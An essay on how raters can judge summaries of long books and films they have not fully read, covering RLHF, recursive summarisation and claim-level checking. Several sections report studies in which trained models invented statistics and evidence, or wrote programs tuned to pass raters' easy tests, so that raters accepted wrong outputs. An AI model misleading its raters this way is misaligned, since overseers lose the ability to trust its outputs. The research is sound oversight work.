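Film summaries can have the same ambiguity. The rater with 80% trust valued the summary with the extra scene at 7.6, because a real scene is worth 9 and an invented one 2. But values of 7 for a real scene and 10 for an invented one also average 7.6. If no rater knows whether a scene is real, the labels can't show that people dislike invented scenes. The developer needs some comparisons by raters who have seen the relevant part of the film. Lang and colleagues mention mixing expensive labels from full observation with cheap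 ones from partial observation.

The rater's beliefs are also hard to specify, since nobody who reads a film summary assigns a probability to every film it could describe. Lang and Forré therefore describe these beliefs in terms of features, higher-level properties such as "the hand grasped the ball". If the developer knew that a rater believed the robot had grasped the ball, the rater's approval would count in favour of grasping, and training would reward real grasps. In this version, the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs, taken over all observations, are varied enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to represent raters' beliefs, but their work is theoretical and they haven't tested this.

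For films, the scheme would also need a way to tell whether a feature is present. Rewarding summaries for describing real scenes requires checking that those scenes are in the film, and that check was missing in the first place.

### An experiment with human raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They used two tasks with known answers so they could compare raters' judgments with the truth.

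The reading task came from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each question has four answers, and three to five people working without a time limit determined which was correct. The researchers kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. Raters saw the passage, the question and the model's argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, far too little time to read the whole passage.

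The programming task came from APPS, a collection of coding problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every test. Raters had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests.

Wen and colleagues trained two small, now old models of about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One learned from people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of question, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This rule matched raters' verdicts almost as well as raters matched one another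 (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

The raters were 35 freelancers with experience in reading tasks and 10 students who knew Python. They earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which outputs came from the trained model. A false positive is a wrong output that a rater accepts as correct.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Mistaken judgments, before and after RLHF | False positives, before and after RLHF |
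|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments on the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, raters approved the models' outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The false positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for reading and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programming. The study's abstract gives these increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, which are percentage points. The relative increase was about 60% in both tasks. The researchers counted false positives only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase can't be explained by the trained model failing on questions that were harder to judge.

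In the first row, raters ended up wrong in more than half of their judgments, so majority voting would tend to make the labels worse.

The raters didn't put less effort into checking the trained model's outputs. They used the full three minutes for both versions in the reading task, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). Both versions made up evidence, but the untrained model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and its argument sometimes supported the other answer. The trained model's arguments were more consistent. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

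The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but typically failed the first test a rater tried. In Lang and colleagues' terms, overestimation rose without a matching rise in real value.

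### How far the set-up explains the result

The time limit alone can't explain the rise, because it was the same for both versions of the model, but it probably affected the level of error. Wen and colleagues used only one limit per task, so their results don't show how many false positives would remain if raters had 10 or 30 minutes per passage.

In a control experiment, the researchers rewarded the models only for truly correct answers and programs. Correctness improved, and false positives rose much less than under the flawed rewards. In the reading task, raters often chose "unsure" because nothing had trained the model to make its arguments convincing. Misleading outputs therefore come from a reward that a convincing mistake can earn, and are not an inevitable result of optimizing against a reward.

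Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading experiment gave the models less information than the original paper disclosed. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could not check an answer. The model in training received only about the first 480 tokens of the passage. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judged this too little to determine the right answer in 86% to 88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. With so little information, it could hardly have learned to answer correctly, so the main way left to raise its score was to make its arguments more persuasive.

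They then gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training. They also switched to a newer model that could handle the length, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, about what guessing would give.

This seriously weakens the original study as evidence about ordinary RLHF. However, the repeat covered only the Chatbot Arena reward and had no human raters, so it doesn't show whether people would also have caught the new model's mistakes more easily. The missing text also doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. When the researchers removed the passages again and kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The choice of model or prompts must therefore have contributed to the original decline.

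This criticism applies less to the programming result. By design, the reward imitated raters who run only a couple of easy tests, and the model learned to write programs that pass easy tests. Still, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the 384-token limit on programs may have encouraged dense code.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the limited information was part of the design, because real raters can't check long texts either. This reply isn't very convincing as a description of ordinary chatbot training, since a developer would normally give the reward model the document a question is about. It fits film summaries better, since the labels may come from people who haven't watched the film.

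But neither study tested the case that matters most here, where the model has the full passage and the reward model doesn't. In the original experiment both lacked it, and in the repeat they either both had it or both lacked it. A film summariser has the whole source and could describe it accurately, but its reward comes from someone who can't check. Testing this case on QuALITY would show how often the model still learns to be accurate.

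Later work supports the general mechanism under a more direct incentive. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained Qwen3 models with a reward that depended only on how far they shifted a listener's belief. On the Old Bailey test set, with a stubborn listener, the models went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Preference labels create a weaker incentive to persuade, because raters also have other reasons to like an output.

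Models trained against a neutral listener used false information at a rate of 0.73, and those trained against a stubborn one at a rate close to 1.0. In the CUDA example with even odds of success, strong suspicion made honesty the better strategy for the agent because the rater penalized one particular sign, the short log. A stubborn listener is harder to persuade but doesn't penalize any particular sign. Telling raters to be harder to please without giving them anything to check could therefore make fabrication worse.

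## Dividing the source into parts a rater can read or watch

Task decomposition is one way to give raters something they can check. A developer splits a task into simpler subtasks, and keeps splitting until a person can judge each of the smallest ones directly. The results of the subtasks then help a person do or judge the whole task. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tested this at OpenAI in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, using whole books, mostly novels, that each took a rater more than 12 hours to read.

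### A tree of summaries

A program cuts the book into chunks of about 600 tokens, or roughly 450 words. A language model summarises each chunk in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarises the result. The process repeats until a single summary covers the whole book. An average book had about 200 chunks and 20 summaries at the next level, and most books needed two more rounds after that.

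A chunk from the middle of a novel is hard to follow on its own, so the model also receives earlier summaries from the same level. When it summarises pages 5 and 6, for example, its input includes the end of the summaries of pages 1 to 4. The same model writes the summaries at every level, because every step is the same task of turning a text into a shorter one.

Raters compare two summaries of the same input. At the bottom of the tree the input is a passage from the book, and higher up it is a series of summaries. Raters look for coverage, accuracy and coherence, and they judge each summary relative to its length, so that a longer one doesn't win just by including more. They check each summary only against its direct input, so a rater at the top of the tree reads a few pages of summaries rather than the book.

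This means that no label rests on a partial view, because the rater sees all the text that the model was asked to summarise. If the model invents a scene when summarising a 450-word passage, the rater will probably notice. Training also rewarded each summary separately, which gave the model no incentive to write chunk summaries that made the final summary look good, but also none to keep a clue that would matter 200 pages later.

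Dividing a book into passages saves raters a lot of time. A rater needed about two and a half minutes to read a passage and a minute and a half to compare two summaries of it. Raters usually compared three summaries in pairs to get more comparisons from each reading. Reading a whole book and writing a summary took more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks. Wu and colleagues estimate that the effort behind 100,000 of their labels and written examples would have covered at most 2,000 whole books.

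The saving is possible because raters check only a sample of the steps, and the model completes the rest of each tree. The labels train the model to summarise short texts well in general, but they don't show that the summaries behind any particular book's final summary are correct.

### Whole-book scores and compounding errors

To find out how good the final summaries were, the researchers needed raters to read the full books, a step they had avoided in training. They used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Two raters read each book, wrote a summary of it, and then scored the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. At 12 hours per book, the reading alone must have taken more than 900 hours.

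The two readers agreed on which model summary was better nearly 80% of the time, slightly more often than OpenAI's raters and researchers had agreed on summaries of short Reddit posts. The best model, a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, received a 6 for over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for over 15%, but its average score was still well below that of the human summaries. Five of the six nonfiction books ranked in the top seven by average score, perhaps because nonfiction chapters depend less on earlier ones.

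Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single step. Each step inherits mistakes from the steps below, and a rater who sees only the direct input can't mark the new summary down for them. One low-scoring summary of the novel *In an Instant* describes Vance searching for "his brother Oz". According to the best human summary, Oz is the narrator's brother and Vance is her sister's boyfriend. If this mistake was made low in the tree, the input at the top already called them brothers, and a rater there would have marked the mistake as accurate and the correct relationship as wrong.

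Omissions compound as well. Suppose an important detail has a 90% chance of surviving each level. Its chance of surviving three levels is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, and its chance of surviving four, the number for a typical book in this study, is about 0.66. Yet a rater at any one level would see a good summary that keeps nine out of ten important details. To keep 90% of them through three levels, each level would have to keep about 96.5%.

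*BookAsSumQA* (2025) describes both the tree and an alternative, which is to keep one running summary and update it after each chunk. This alternative puts early details through many more steps than the tree does. In a book of 65 chunks, if a detail from the first chunk has a 99% chance of surviving each update, it has a 53% chance of reaching the final summary.

Adding labels from the upper levels didn't fix these problems. Wu and colleagues first trained models only on the opening of each book, which consisted of the first 10 to 13 chunks and the one summary that combines them. These models did about as well on whole books as models trained on steps from the entire tree. The last of the large full-tree models, which had the most labels, was noticeably worse than the one before it.

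The researchers offer several explanations without settling on one. Raters at the upper levels often read poor summaries, and they agreed with one another less when their input was less coherent, so their labels were noisier. Only about a third of the training steps used passages from the book, although such passages make up most of a real tree. That could explain why the best full-tree model summarized passages somewhat worse but wrote better summaries higher up. It doesn't explain why the last full-tree model was worse at every level. Each round of training also changed the lower summaries, so the model's inputs kept differing from those it had been trained on. The researchers had tuned the large models very little, and they could not rule out a bug or bad luck.

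The result means labels can cost less, since a few thousand words per book were enough. It also means the study gives no evidence that judging summaries of summaries improves the final summary.

### Details whose importance shows only later

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he is inviting her to dance, but the model had only the passage and some earlier summaries, and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A rater with the same passage could easily have approved this. The mistake then passes into the summaries higher in the tree, which are likely to keep it because an engagement is a major plot event.

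In a detective story, a muddy boot in chapter 2 may identify the murderer in chapter 30, but a good summary of chapter 2 would leave it out. The chance that the boot appears in the first-level summary may be close to zero, not the 90% used in the calculation above. Careful raters would lower it further, because their instructions told them to penalize small details.

A theme can also disappear when the evidence for it is scattered across the book. Wu and colleagues give the example of small signs of growing love or resentment, each too minor for a chapter summary. If a book has 20 such signs and each has a 10% chance of appearing in a chunk summary, about two will appear, and whoever works on the next level will see two stray remarks rather than a pattern. Raters who had read the books often reported this kind of failure. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned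 the presidency.

A small test shows how much the tree discards because nobody knows yet what will matter. The researchers took 100 questions about books and film scripts and judged that the final summary clearly answered 10. When they reran the whole tree for each question, with the question attached at every step, the result answered 29. Both figures are too low because many of the questions turned out to belong to a different text, but the difference suggests that much of the missing information was available at the bottom of the tree. Rerunning the tree takes a lot of work, since every question needs a new one, and it helps only someone who already has a question.

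Letting raters consult the book when their input is confusing would help with some of these errors. Wu and colleagues liked this idea but left it for later, partly because their model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) tried something similar for the model rather than the rater, giving it sentences from the original book along with the lower-level summaries at each merging step. When they checked the summaries of one novel by hand, 59.1% of claims were correct with the ordinary tree and 72.7% with the source sentences added. These percentages are consistent with summaries of about 22 claims, so the gain may be only three claims.

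Replacing the lower summaries with source sentences reduced the share correct to 48.8%. The three methods came in the same order on an automatic score for 194 novels, which measures how well the facts in a summary match those in an expert's plot summary. The ordinary tree scored 42.2, the tree with added sentences 45.6, and sentences alone 23.5. Ou and Lapata found that summaries made from sentences alone dwelt on casual dialogue and scenery. The lower summaries seem to be needed for coverage and the source for faithfulness, and a rater would probably benefit from both too.

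Today's models can take in a whole novel at once, so they no longer need the tree to write a summary, but raters still need 12 hours to read the novel. A developer could let the model work from the full text and give raters the tree as a guide to the book. But if the tree contained a mistake, raters would mark down any summary that got that point right, as in the case of Vance and Oz.

### From passages to scenes

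*Video ReCap* (Islam, Ho and colleagues, 2024) built the same kind of tree for video. Its model describes a clip every four seconds, combines those descriptions into one for each three-minute segment, and combines the segment descriptions into a summary of the whole video. A 90-minute film would have 1,350 clip descriptions and 30 segment descriptions. A rater could check a clip description in seconds, and a segment description in a few minutes by watching the segment instead of relying on the clip descriptions.

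However, the bottom level of a video tree loses more information than the bottom level of a book tree. An author has already chosen what to put into words, and a rater can compare a summary with those words. A few seconds of film contain faces, clothes, objects, gestures and light, and any short description leaves out nearly all of this detail.

Raters who judge the segment descriptions and the final summary work from text, so they cannot recover details that the clip descriptions omit. Suppose the heroine burns a letter, and the clip description reads "a woman puts paper in the fire". The description would be the same if she were burning a shopping list, so no rater working from the text could tell which film they were judging, and using more raters or more careful ones would not help.

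*RAVEN* (2026), which describes a visual memory system for navigation, reports that a model captioned an image of chicken thighs as "meat in a refrigerator", so a search for chicken thighs could fail. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) tested the effect of captioning on Shapestacks, a visual task whose possible answers are also visual. When GPT-5.4 turned those answers into captions, a Gemini model's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.1%.

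The loss also appears with questions about whole videos. In *OACap*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3.8-27B describe each video in a single pass, without being given the questions, and then answer them from the description alone. It got 76% right for short videos, 65% for medium-length ones and 64% for long ones, compared with 87% overall when it answered from the video. Shi and colleagues caution that the two conditions aren't strictly comparable. When working from the description, the model also had to decline to answer if the description was insufficient, which counted as a wrong answer.

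Their own system compares its draft with the evidence gathered so far and goes back to the video when something is missing or unsupported. It can enlarge part of a frame, look at more frames from a brief action, or read on-screen text. This can add facts the model had not observed, which rewriting the text could not do. With these descriptions, the scores rose to 80%, 73% and 67%.

For many questions, though, a description is enough. In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) had one model caption the frames of a video separately, without seeing the question, and another answer from the captions. On 23 of 78 sets of questions, the second model's accuracy was within five percentage points of that of a third model that looked at the video, and on nine sets it was higher. The third model usually saw only the same 32 frames, so the comparison is little help in judging how well captions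 work for brief events between frames. A rater using captions may be able to tell whether the heroine leaves the house, but not what she burned.

*Video ReCap* also shows how the problem can get into the data researchers use as correct answers. The team paid 91 people to write 8,267 summaries of first-person videos lasting 10 to 100 minutes. They worked from machine-written captions, one for every three minutes, and an animated image made from a few frames, rather than the full videos. The instructions warned that the captions could be wrong or out of order and let annotators leave out whatever didn't make sense, which would not remove mistakes that sounded plausible.

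Islam and colleagues then scored their model by how closely its wording matched these summaries. The model scored 23.2 with only the lower-level text, 25.6 with only the video and 28.1 with both. Human summaries written largely from captions should, if anything, favour a model that works from captions, so the true benefit of keeping the video may be greater. The test can't reveal events that the captions missed, because the human summaries would usually lack them too.

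### A tree that leads back to the video

The loss is less serious if the rater can go from any description to the footage it describes. *VideoTrail* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that makes this possible for YouTube videos. A model divides the video into at most seven segments, then divides each of those into at most five, and so on for up to four layers. Every segment has a title, a still image, a short summary and keywords, and clicking on it plays that part of the video. A 30-minute video takes about seven minutes to process and yields around 200 segments.

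In a test, 16 people each answered four questions about one 35-minute video using VideoTrail and four about another using ordinary YouTube, including its AI chat. With VideoTrail, they were about 12 percentage points more accurate and finished about 50 seconds sooner. The participants were 18 to 30 years old and came from university mailing lists. Their task was similar to that of a rater checking a film for a burned letter that only one of two summaries mentions.

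The researchers also tested the descriptions themselves. Twenty annotators made 1,160 judgments about four videos of about eight and a half minutes. They rated segments from VideoTrail and from a baseline, ARC-Chapter, on a scale from 1 to 7. ARC-Chapter is a model that divides videos into chapters, and the researchers applied it repeatedly to get deeper layers.

| Layer | All criteria, baseline | All criteria, VideoTrail | Faithfulness, baseline | Faithfulness, VideoTrail |
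|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (whole video) | 5.44 | 5.49 | 5.75 | 5.85 |
| 2 | 5.49 | 5.33 | 5.53 | 5.48 |
| 3 (finest tested) | 4.14 | 5.43 | 4.43 | 5.80 |

Only the differences in the third layer were statistically significant. VideoTrail's ratings hardly changed with depth, while the baseline's dropped sharply, so quality doesn't have to decline as a model divides a video more finely. However, the baseline was not designed for repeated division, so it is a weak comparison in the third layer. The ratings are also general impressions, and a faithfulness rating of 5.80 doesn't measure how many descriptions contained a false statement. Results from four short videos also may not hold for a feature film.

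Yeh and colleagues designed VideoTrail for viewers and did not use it to collect preference labels. Some of what they observed would be a concern if raters used it. One participant said that after reading the titles and summaries, "I don't even need to click on the video." A rater who did the same would again be judging one machine-written text by another, without watching the video.

The search function has a related weakness because it starts at the top layer and opens only the segments that look relevant to the query, skipping everything beneath the others. If the summary of a long segment gives no hint of the burned letter, the search may never reach the clip that shows it. The rater would then get no result for a scene that is in the film, and might mark the accurate summary as the one with the invented detail.

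## Dividing the summary into claims and finding the evidence for each

A developer can also divide the summary instead of the source. Raters then answer a series of small questions, such as whether the heroine burns the letter, rather than judging the whole summary at once. Someone splits the summary into claims, finds the part of the source that bears on each claim, labels the claim as supported or not, and combines the labels into a score.

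Suppose a summary says that the heroine quarrels with her sister, then burns the letter and leaves for Lisbon. This sentence describes three events and their order. A rater might find that all three events happen but the quarrel comes last, so the order needs its own claim. Each claim also has to make sense by itself, with names in place of pronouns, because the rater may see it without the surrounding text.

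Raters often need more labels than "faithful" and "unfaithful". *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) adds a third for sentences that are faithful on one reading but not on another, and sets aside sentences that state no fact. Developers also have to decide how raters should treat correct information from outside the source. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues checked summaries of science articles against the articles alone, and human-written summaries scored below the average of five models. The human-written summaries' scores recovered once the researchers checked the claims against outside knowledge, because human writers more often add background on purpose. Such background is an error under a strict faithfulness standard, so a developer who wants summaries to include explanations needs a separate label for it.

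### One score from many labels

Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LONGEVAL*, tested whether separate labels make raters more consistent. They used 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles, some by people and some by models. Three experienced freelancers labelled every claim, usually a single clause, with 1 if the source supported it and 0 if not. The faithfulness score is the average:

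F = (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ) / n

Here n is the number of claims and each F on the right is one label. A summary with 18 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.9, or 90 points out of 100.

The researchers compared these scores with overall ratings of the same summaries. For the stories, the spread between raters (the standard deviation of their scores for one summary) fell from 18.5 points with overall ratings to 6.8 with these scores. For the articles, it fell from 11.8 to 7.3. The improvement was smaller, from 11.7 to 9.3, when the researchers stopped the models from copying long phrases from the articles. Both methods ranked the summarisers in the same order, so the overall ratings were still of some use despite being noisier.

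A small spread in raters' scores doesn't show that their labels are right, because averaging hides individual mistakes. If each rater had a 10% chance of mislabelling each of a summary's 20 claims, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 6.7 points, close to the result for the stories. If 18 of those claims were supported, the scores would average 82 instead of the correct 90.

Separate labels do help with a different problem, which is that people who judge a whole summary at once seem to forgive isolated errors. Under a strict rule, a single error makes the summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five AI models label each sentence of summaries that people had already judged as wholes. On two of four datasets, the human verdicts matched the average of the sentence labels more closely than they matched the strict rule, whichever model supplied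 the labels. On the other two, this held for three of the five models. A person then reviewed a sample of 78 sentences that all five models had labeled unfaithful, taken from summaries that people had accepted, and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful.

When each claim has its own label, the developer can decide afterwards how to score the summary. A summary with two false claims out of 20 scores 90 if the labels are averaged, but fails under a strict rule that every claim must be true. Both rules treat a wrong coat colour the same as an invented murder. Krishna and colleagues gave every claim equal weight, and they note that a claim's importance depends on the subject and on who reads the summary.

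### Finding the right passage

To check a claim about a long text, raters first have to find the passage that shows whether it is true. In a second experiment, the researchers changed 50 claims from human-written story summaries by swapping names or adding negations, and left 50 others unchanged. Some raters saw the story with up to five sentences highlighted by software, some saw highlights the researchers had chosen by hand, and some saw no highlights.

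Highlighting made almost no difference overall. Raters labelled 93% of claims correctly without highlights and 92% with highlights chosen by either software or the researchers. The median time per claim was 41 seconds without highlights and 48 seconds with the software's. Highlights did speed up the first five claims of a summary, from 116 seconds each to 85 with the software's and 60 with the researchers'. After that, raters knew the story well enough to find the evidence without highlights.

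Five raters also answered questions about their experience. They found highlights useful mainly when a summary was mostly correct or copied the source's wording. If a claim was false, there was often no supporting passage to highlight, and raters had to search the whole text before rejecting it. Almost all of them thought they needed to read the entire source first.

Splitting a summary into claims therefore makes raters' judgments more precise, but raters still need to know the source. The 93% figure comes from people who had the full text of a roughly 5,000-word story, and it would probably be much lower for people who had watched nine minutes of a film.

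### Checking only some of the claims

Raters can save time by checking a random sample of claims. Suppose a summary contains 20 claims, two of them false, and a rater checks five. The chance that the sample misses the first false claim is 15/20, and if it does, the chance that it also misses the second is 14/19. The sample therefore misses both 55% of the time, and the rater finds at least one false claim 45% of the time. The table gives the chance of finding at least one in other cases, assuming the rater labels every checked claim correctly.

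| False claims among 20 | 5 checked | 10 checked | 15 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 45% | 76% | 95% |
| 5 | 81% | 98% | almost 100% |

Krishna and colleagues found that checking half of the claims was usually enough to rank summaries. The rank correlation with the full scores (Kendall's τ) was between 0.78 and 0.89, although the spread between raters rose by 30% to 40%. They warn that a partial check may fail when summaries have very few errors, and the models they tested rarely produced such summaries. Sampling therefore becomes less useful as models improve. If one of a summary's 20 claims is false, a rater who checks a random half will miss it half of the time.

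For preference labels, the rater only needs to determine which summary is worse. Suppose one summary has two false claims among 20, another has four, and the rater checks five from each. The rater will find more false claims in the worse summary 50% of the time, the same number in both 35% of the time, and more in the better summary 15% of the time. If the rater breaks ties with a coin toss, about 67% of the labels will be right.

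That is only modestly better than guessing, but the mistakes are random, whereas the raters who watched a tenth of the film shared a bias. Adding raters therefore makes the majority more accurate. The developer has to choose which claims are checked, because raters who choose for themselves will probably favour the easy ones, and training would then teach the model to make things up in claims that are harder to check.

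### Raters who had already read the book

For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired people who had already read the books for pleasure, so they did not have to pay for reading time. Fourteen raters covered 26 books, nearly all of them novels, with an average length of 121,000 tokens. The researchers preferred books from 2023 and 2024, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Five models summarised each book, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims.

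Raters labelled each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. They gave reasons and quotations, and they could search the full text. Labelling the five summaries of a book took about 11 hours and cost $200, or $40 per summary. Second readers labelled 115 claims from two of the books and chose the same label as the first readers 91% of the time.

The price per preference label could be lower than this suggests. Once a rater has labelled the claims in five summaries of the same book, a developer can compare any two summaries, which gives ten pairs at $20 each. At that rate, 65,000 comparisons, the number OpenAI collected for short Reddit posts, would cost $1.3 million. The same approach could work for popular films, which many people have recently seen, but not for a new film or a company's recorded meetings.

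The scores for the models are now out of date. Raters found 91% of claims faithful in summaries by the best model, Claude 3 Opus, and 69% in those by the worst, Mixtral. Only four of the 130 summaries were faithful throughout. Liu and colleagues tested newer models, asking people to rate summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two others on five-point scales. Human-written summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 seemed more coherent than the human ones.

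The types of false claims probably matter more than how many each model made. Of the 205 that Kim and colleagues analysed, 39% concerned the state of a character or relationship and 32% an event. The book directly contradicted 37% of the claims, while 50% could be refuted only by indirect reasoning. For example, one summary described a character stirring up tensions with a palace server. The rater explained that the encounter only showed another character being protective and that nothing in the book implied tension. Someone searching the book for a sentence that contradicts this claim would not find one.

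### How well later models check claims about books

In 2024, the researchers also tested whether models could replace the raters. The best method, which gave Claude 3 Opus the entire book and one claim at a time, reached an F1 score of 0.58 for detecting false claims. F1 combines the share of false claims a checker finds with the share of the claims it flags that are actually false, and a perfect score is 1.

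NoCha, a benchmark of 1,001 pairs of claims about recent novels, uses a stricter test. A model gets credit for a pair only if it accepts the true claim and rejects the false one, so guessing gives 25%. The claims in one pair differ on whether a character can work out what kind of portal a magical key opens. She cannot, because the supposed key is really a cure for poisoning. Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025) report in *CLIPPER* that OpenAI's o1-preview, the leading model at the time, got 67.4% of the pairs right, far below human performance.

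*LongNovel* (2026) tested newer models on whole summaries of stretches of novels. Some of the summaries contained planted errors. With about 100,000 tokens of source text, DeepSeek-v4-flash reached a balanced accuracy of 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5. GPT-5.2 reached 0.74, or 0.75 when told to reason step by step. The test used only 100 summaries at this length, so the uncertainty range for the best result is wide, from 0.75 to 0.90. These scores can't be compared directly with those from FABLES or NoCha, and the strongest current models may do better.

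Splitting the summary didn't always help the models. *LongNovel* also describes a method that matches short pieces of the summary with passages from the novel and rejects the summary if any piece fails. With 64,000 tokens of source, this raised GPT-5.2's accuracy slightly, from 0.81 to 0.83, but lowered that of the older DeepSeek-v3 from 0.68 to 0.51. Small error rates add up under this rule. A checker that wrongly rejects 5% of true claims will reject about 64% of faithful summaries with 20 claims, because 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36.

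### Omissions, emphasis and events that never happen

A list of claims can't reveal omissions because, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) notes, an omission leaves no text to verify. Omissions were among the most common complaints in *FABLES*. In their general comments, raters criticised omissions in 52% of the best model's summaries and 85% of the worst model's. Depending on the model, between 33% and 65% of summaries lacked key events.

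Averaging claim labels encourages omissions. A summary that says only "the heroine receives a letter" scores 100, and a model trained on this score alone would learn to make few, safe claims. To measure coverage, someone has to list the important facts in the source and check which ones the summary includes. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) does this for questions about images, with separate scores for covering the essential facts and for avoiding contradictions. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than GPT-5 on coverage (68.4% to 59.9%) but lower on avoiding contradictions (57.3% to 64.7%).

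Writing the second list normally takes a person who knows the whole source. In medicine, past summaries can partly replace that person. In *OmitEHR*, Lin (2026) trained a model to predict which sentences of a patient's record clinicians would include in a summary. The system flags important sentences that a new summary doesn't cover, at a cost of 3 to 13 cents per summary. A developer could try the same approach with published plot summaries of films, though a system that learned what usually matters might overlook a film's one unusual clue.

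Models seem to have more trouble noticing omissions than people do. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which models compared an original document with an edited one. They detected inserted text well, but their scores were on average 57% lower for deleted text. The paper also cites a study in which physicians caught omissions in clinical notes about as often as objective errors, but physicians know what a note should contain. In the experiment described earlier on moral judgments about pictures, ordinary participants reported omissions much less often than invented details, so raters may need a list of expected facts too.

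Emphasis is also a property of the whole summary. If 16 of 20 claims concern the last ten minutes of a film, every claim can be true and the summary can still misrepresent the film. Raters in FABLES found that at least a fifth of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus gave too much weight to the book's ending. They also criticised the chronology of between a third and three fifths of each model's summaries. Checking individual claims misses this problem when the claims don't mention the order of events.

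The list does include claims that something never happens. As with the unopened letter, a single scene can refute such a claim, but confirming it takes the whole film. Refuting an invented event also takes the whole film, although one scene would be enough to confirm a real event. In FABLES, a summary of the novel *Yellowface* said that a dead writer's mother confronts the narrator about a stolen manuscript. The rater rejected this claim because the confrontation never happens, which no quotation could prove.

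In *VidOmni-Bench*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of a video contains the evidence needed to check model-written descriptions. The average was 54%, compared with 3.4% for the questions in Video-MME, a widely used video test. Accuracy on short-answer questions is therefore weak evidence of how much viewing a full description requires.

### Summaries that cite their evidence

A model can do part of the search by citing a quotation from the book or a timestamp in the film for each claim, so the rater has one place to check. Models can be good at finding such places. In *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, Thai and Iyyer (2025) gave models a whole novel and a piece of literary criticism with a quotation removed, and asked for the missing quotation. Gemini 2.5 Pro found it in 25 of 40 cases, taking about 45 seconds each. An expert who had read the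 novels found it in 22, taking about 12 minutes each.

A program can confirm that a quotation appears in the book, but that doesn't show the quotation supports the claim. One critic calls the villain of *The Scarlet Letter* melodramatic and quotes the moment when horror twists across his face. Three leading models instead chose a genuine quotation about his furrowed face and uneven shoulders, but it didn't illustrate the critic's point.

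Citations can also be incomplete. Pham and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write claims about entire novels and explain them with references to chapters. Of 52 claims, 29% were valid but had explanations that missed the right chapters. One claim, about Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, concerned a character hidden in a nursing home. The explanation cited four chapters but omitted the one that mentions the nursing home, so a rater who read only the cited chapters might reject a true claim. This type of error fell to 4.6% when the model worked from chapter outlines.

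A genuine citation that supports a false claim is the greater danger for training. Suppose the heroine says in minute 40 that she has burned the letter, and in minute 85 she takes it out of the piano. A summary could claim that she burned it and cite minute 40. A rater who plays only that minute would approve the claim, and training would reinforce the mistake.

Short quotations often lack context even when people choose them. Raters in FABLES picked passages that said "she" where the claim gave a name, and these passages wouldn't help anyone who hadn't read the book. GPT-4 Turbo judged claims less accurately from these quotations than from the full text. One rater pointed out that an accurate citation for a claim about style would be the whole book.

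Citations help only if raters open them. On the public website discussed earlier, answers with irrelevant citations did almost as well as answers with relevant ones. A developer could give credit only for citations that a rater has opened and found sufficient, and ask the rater to watch a few minutes before and after each timestamp.

### What a transcript can settle

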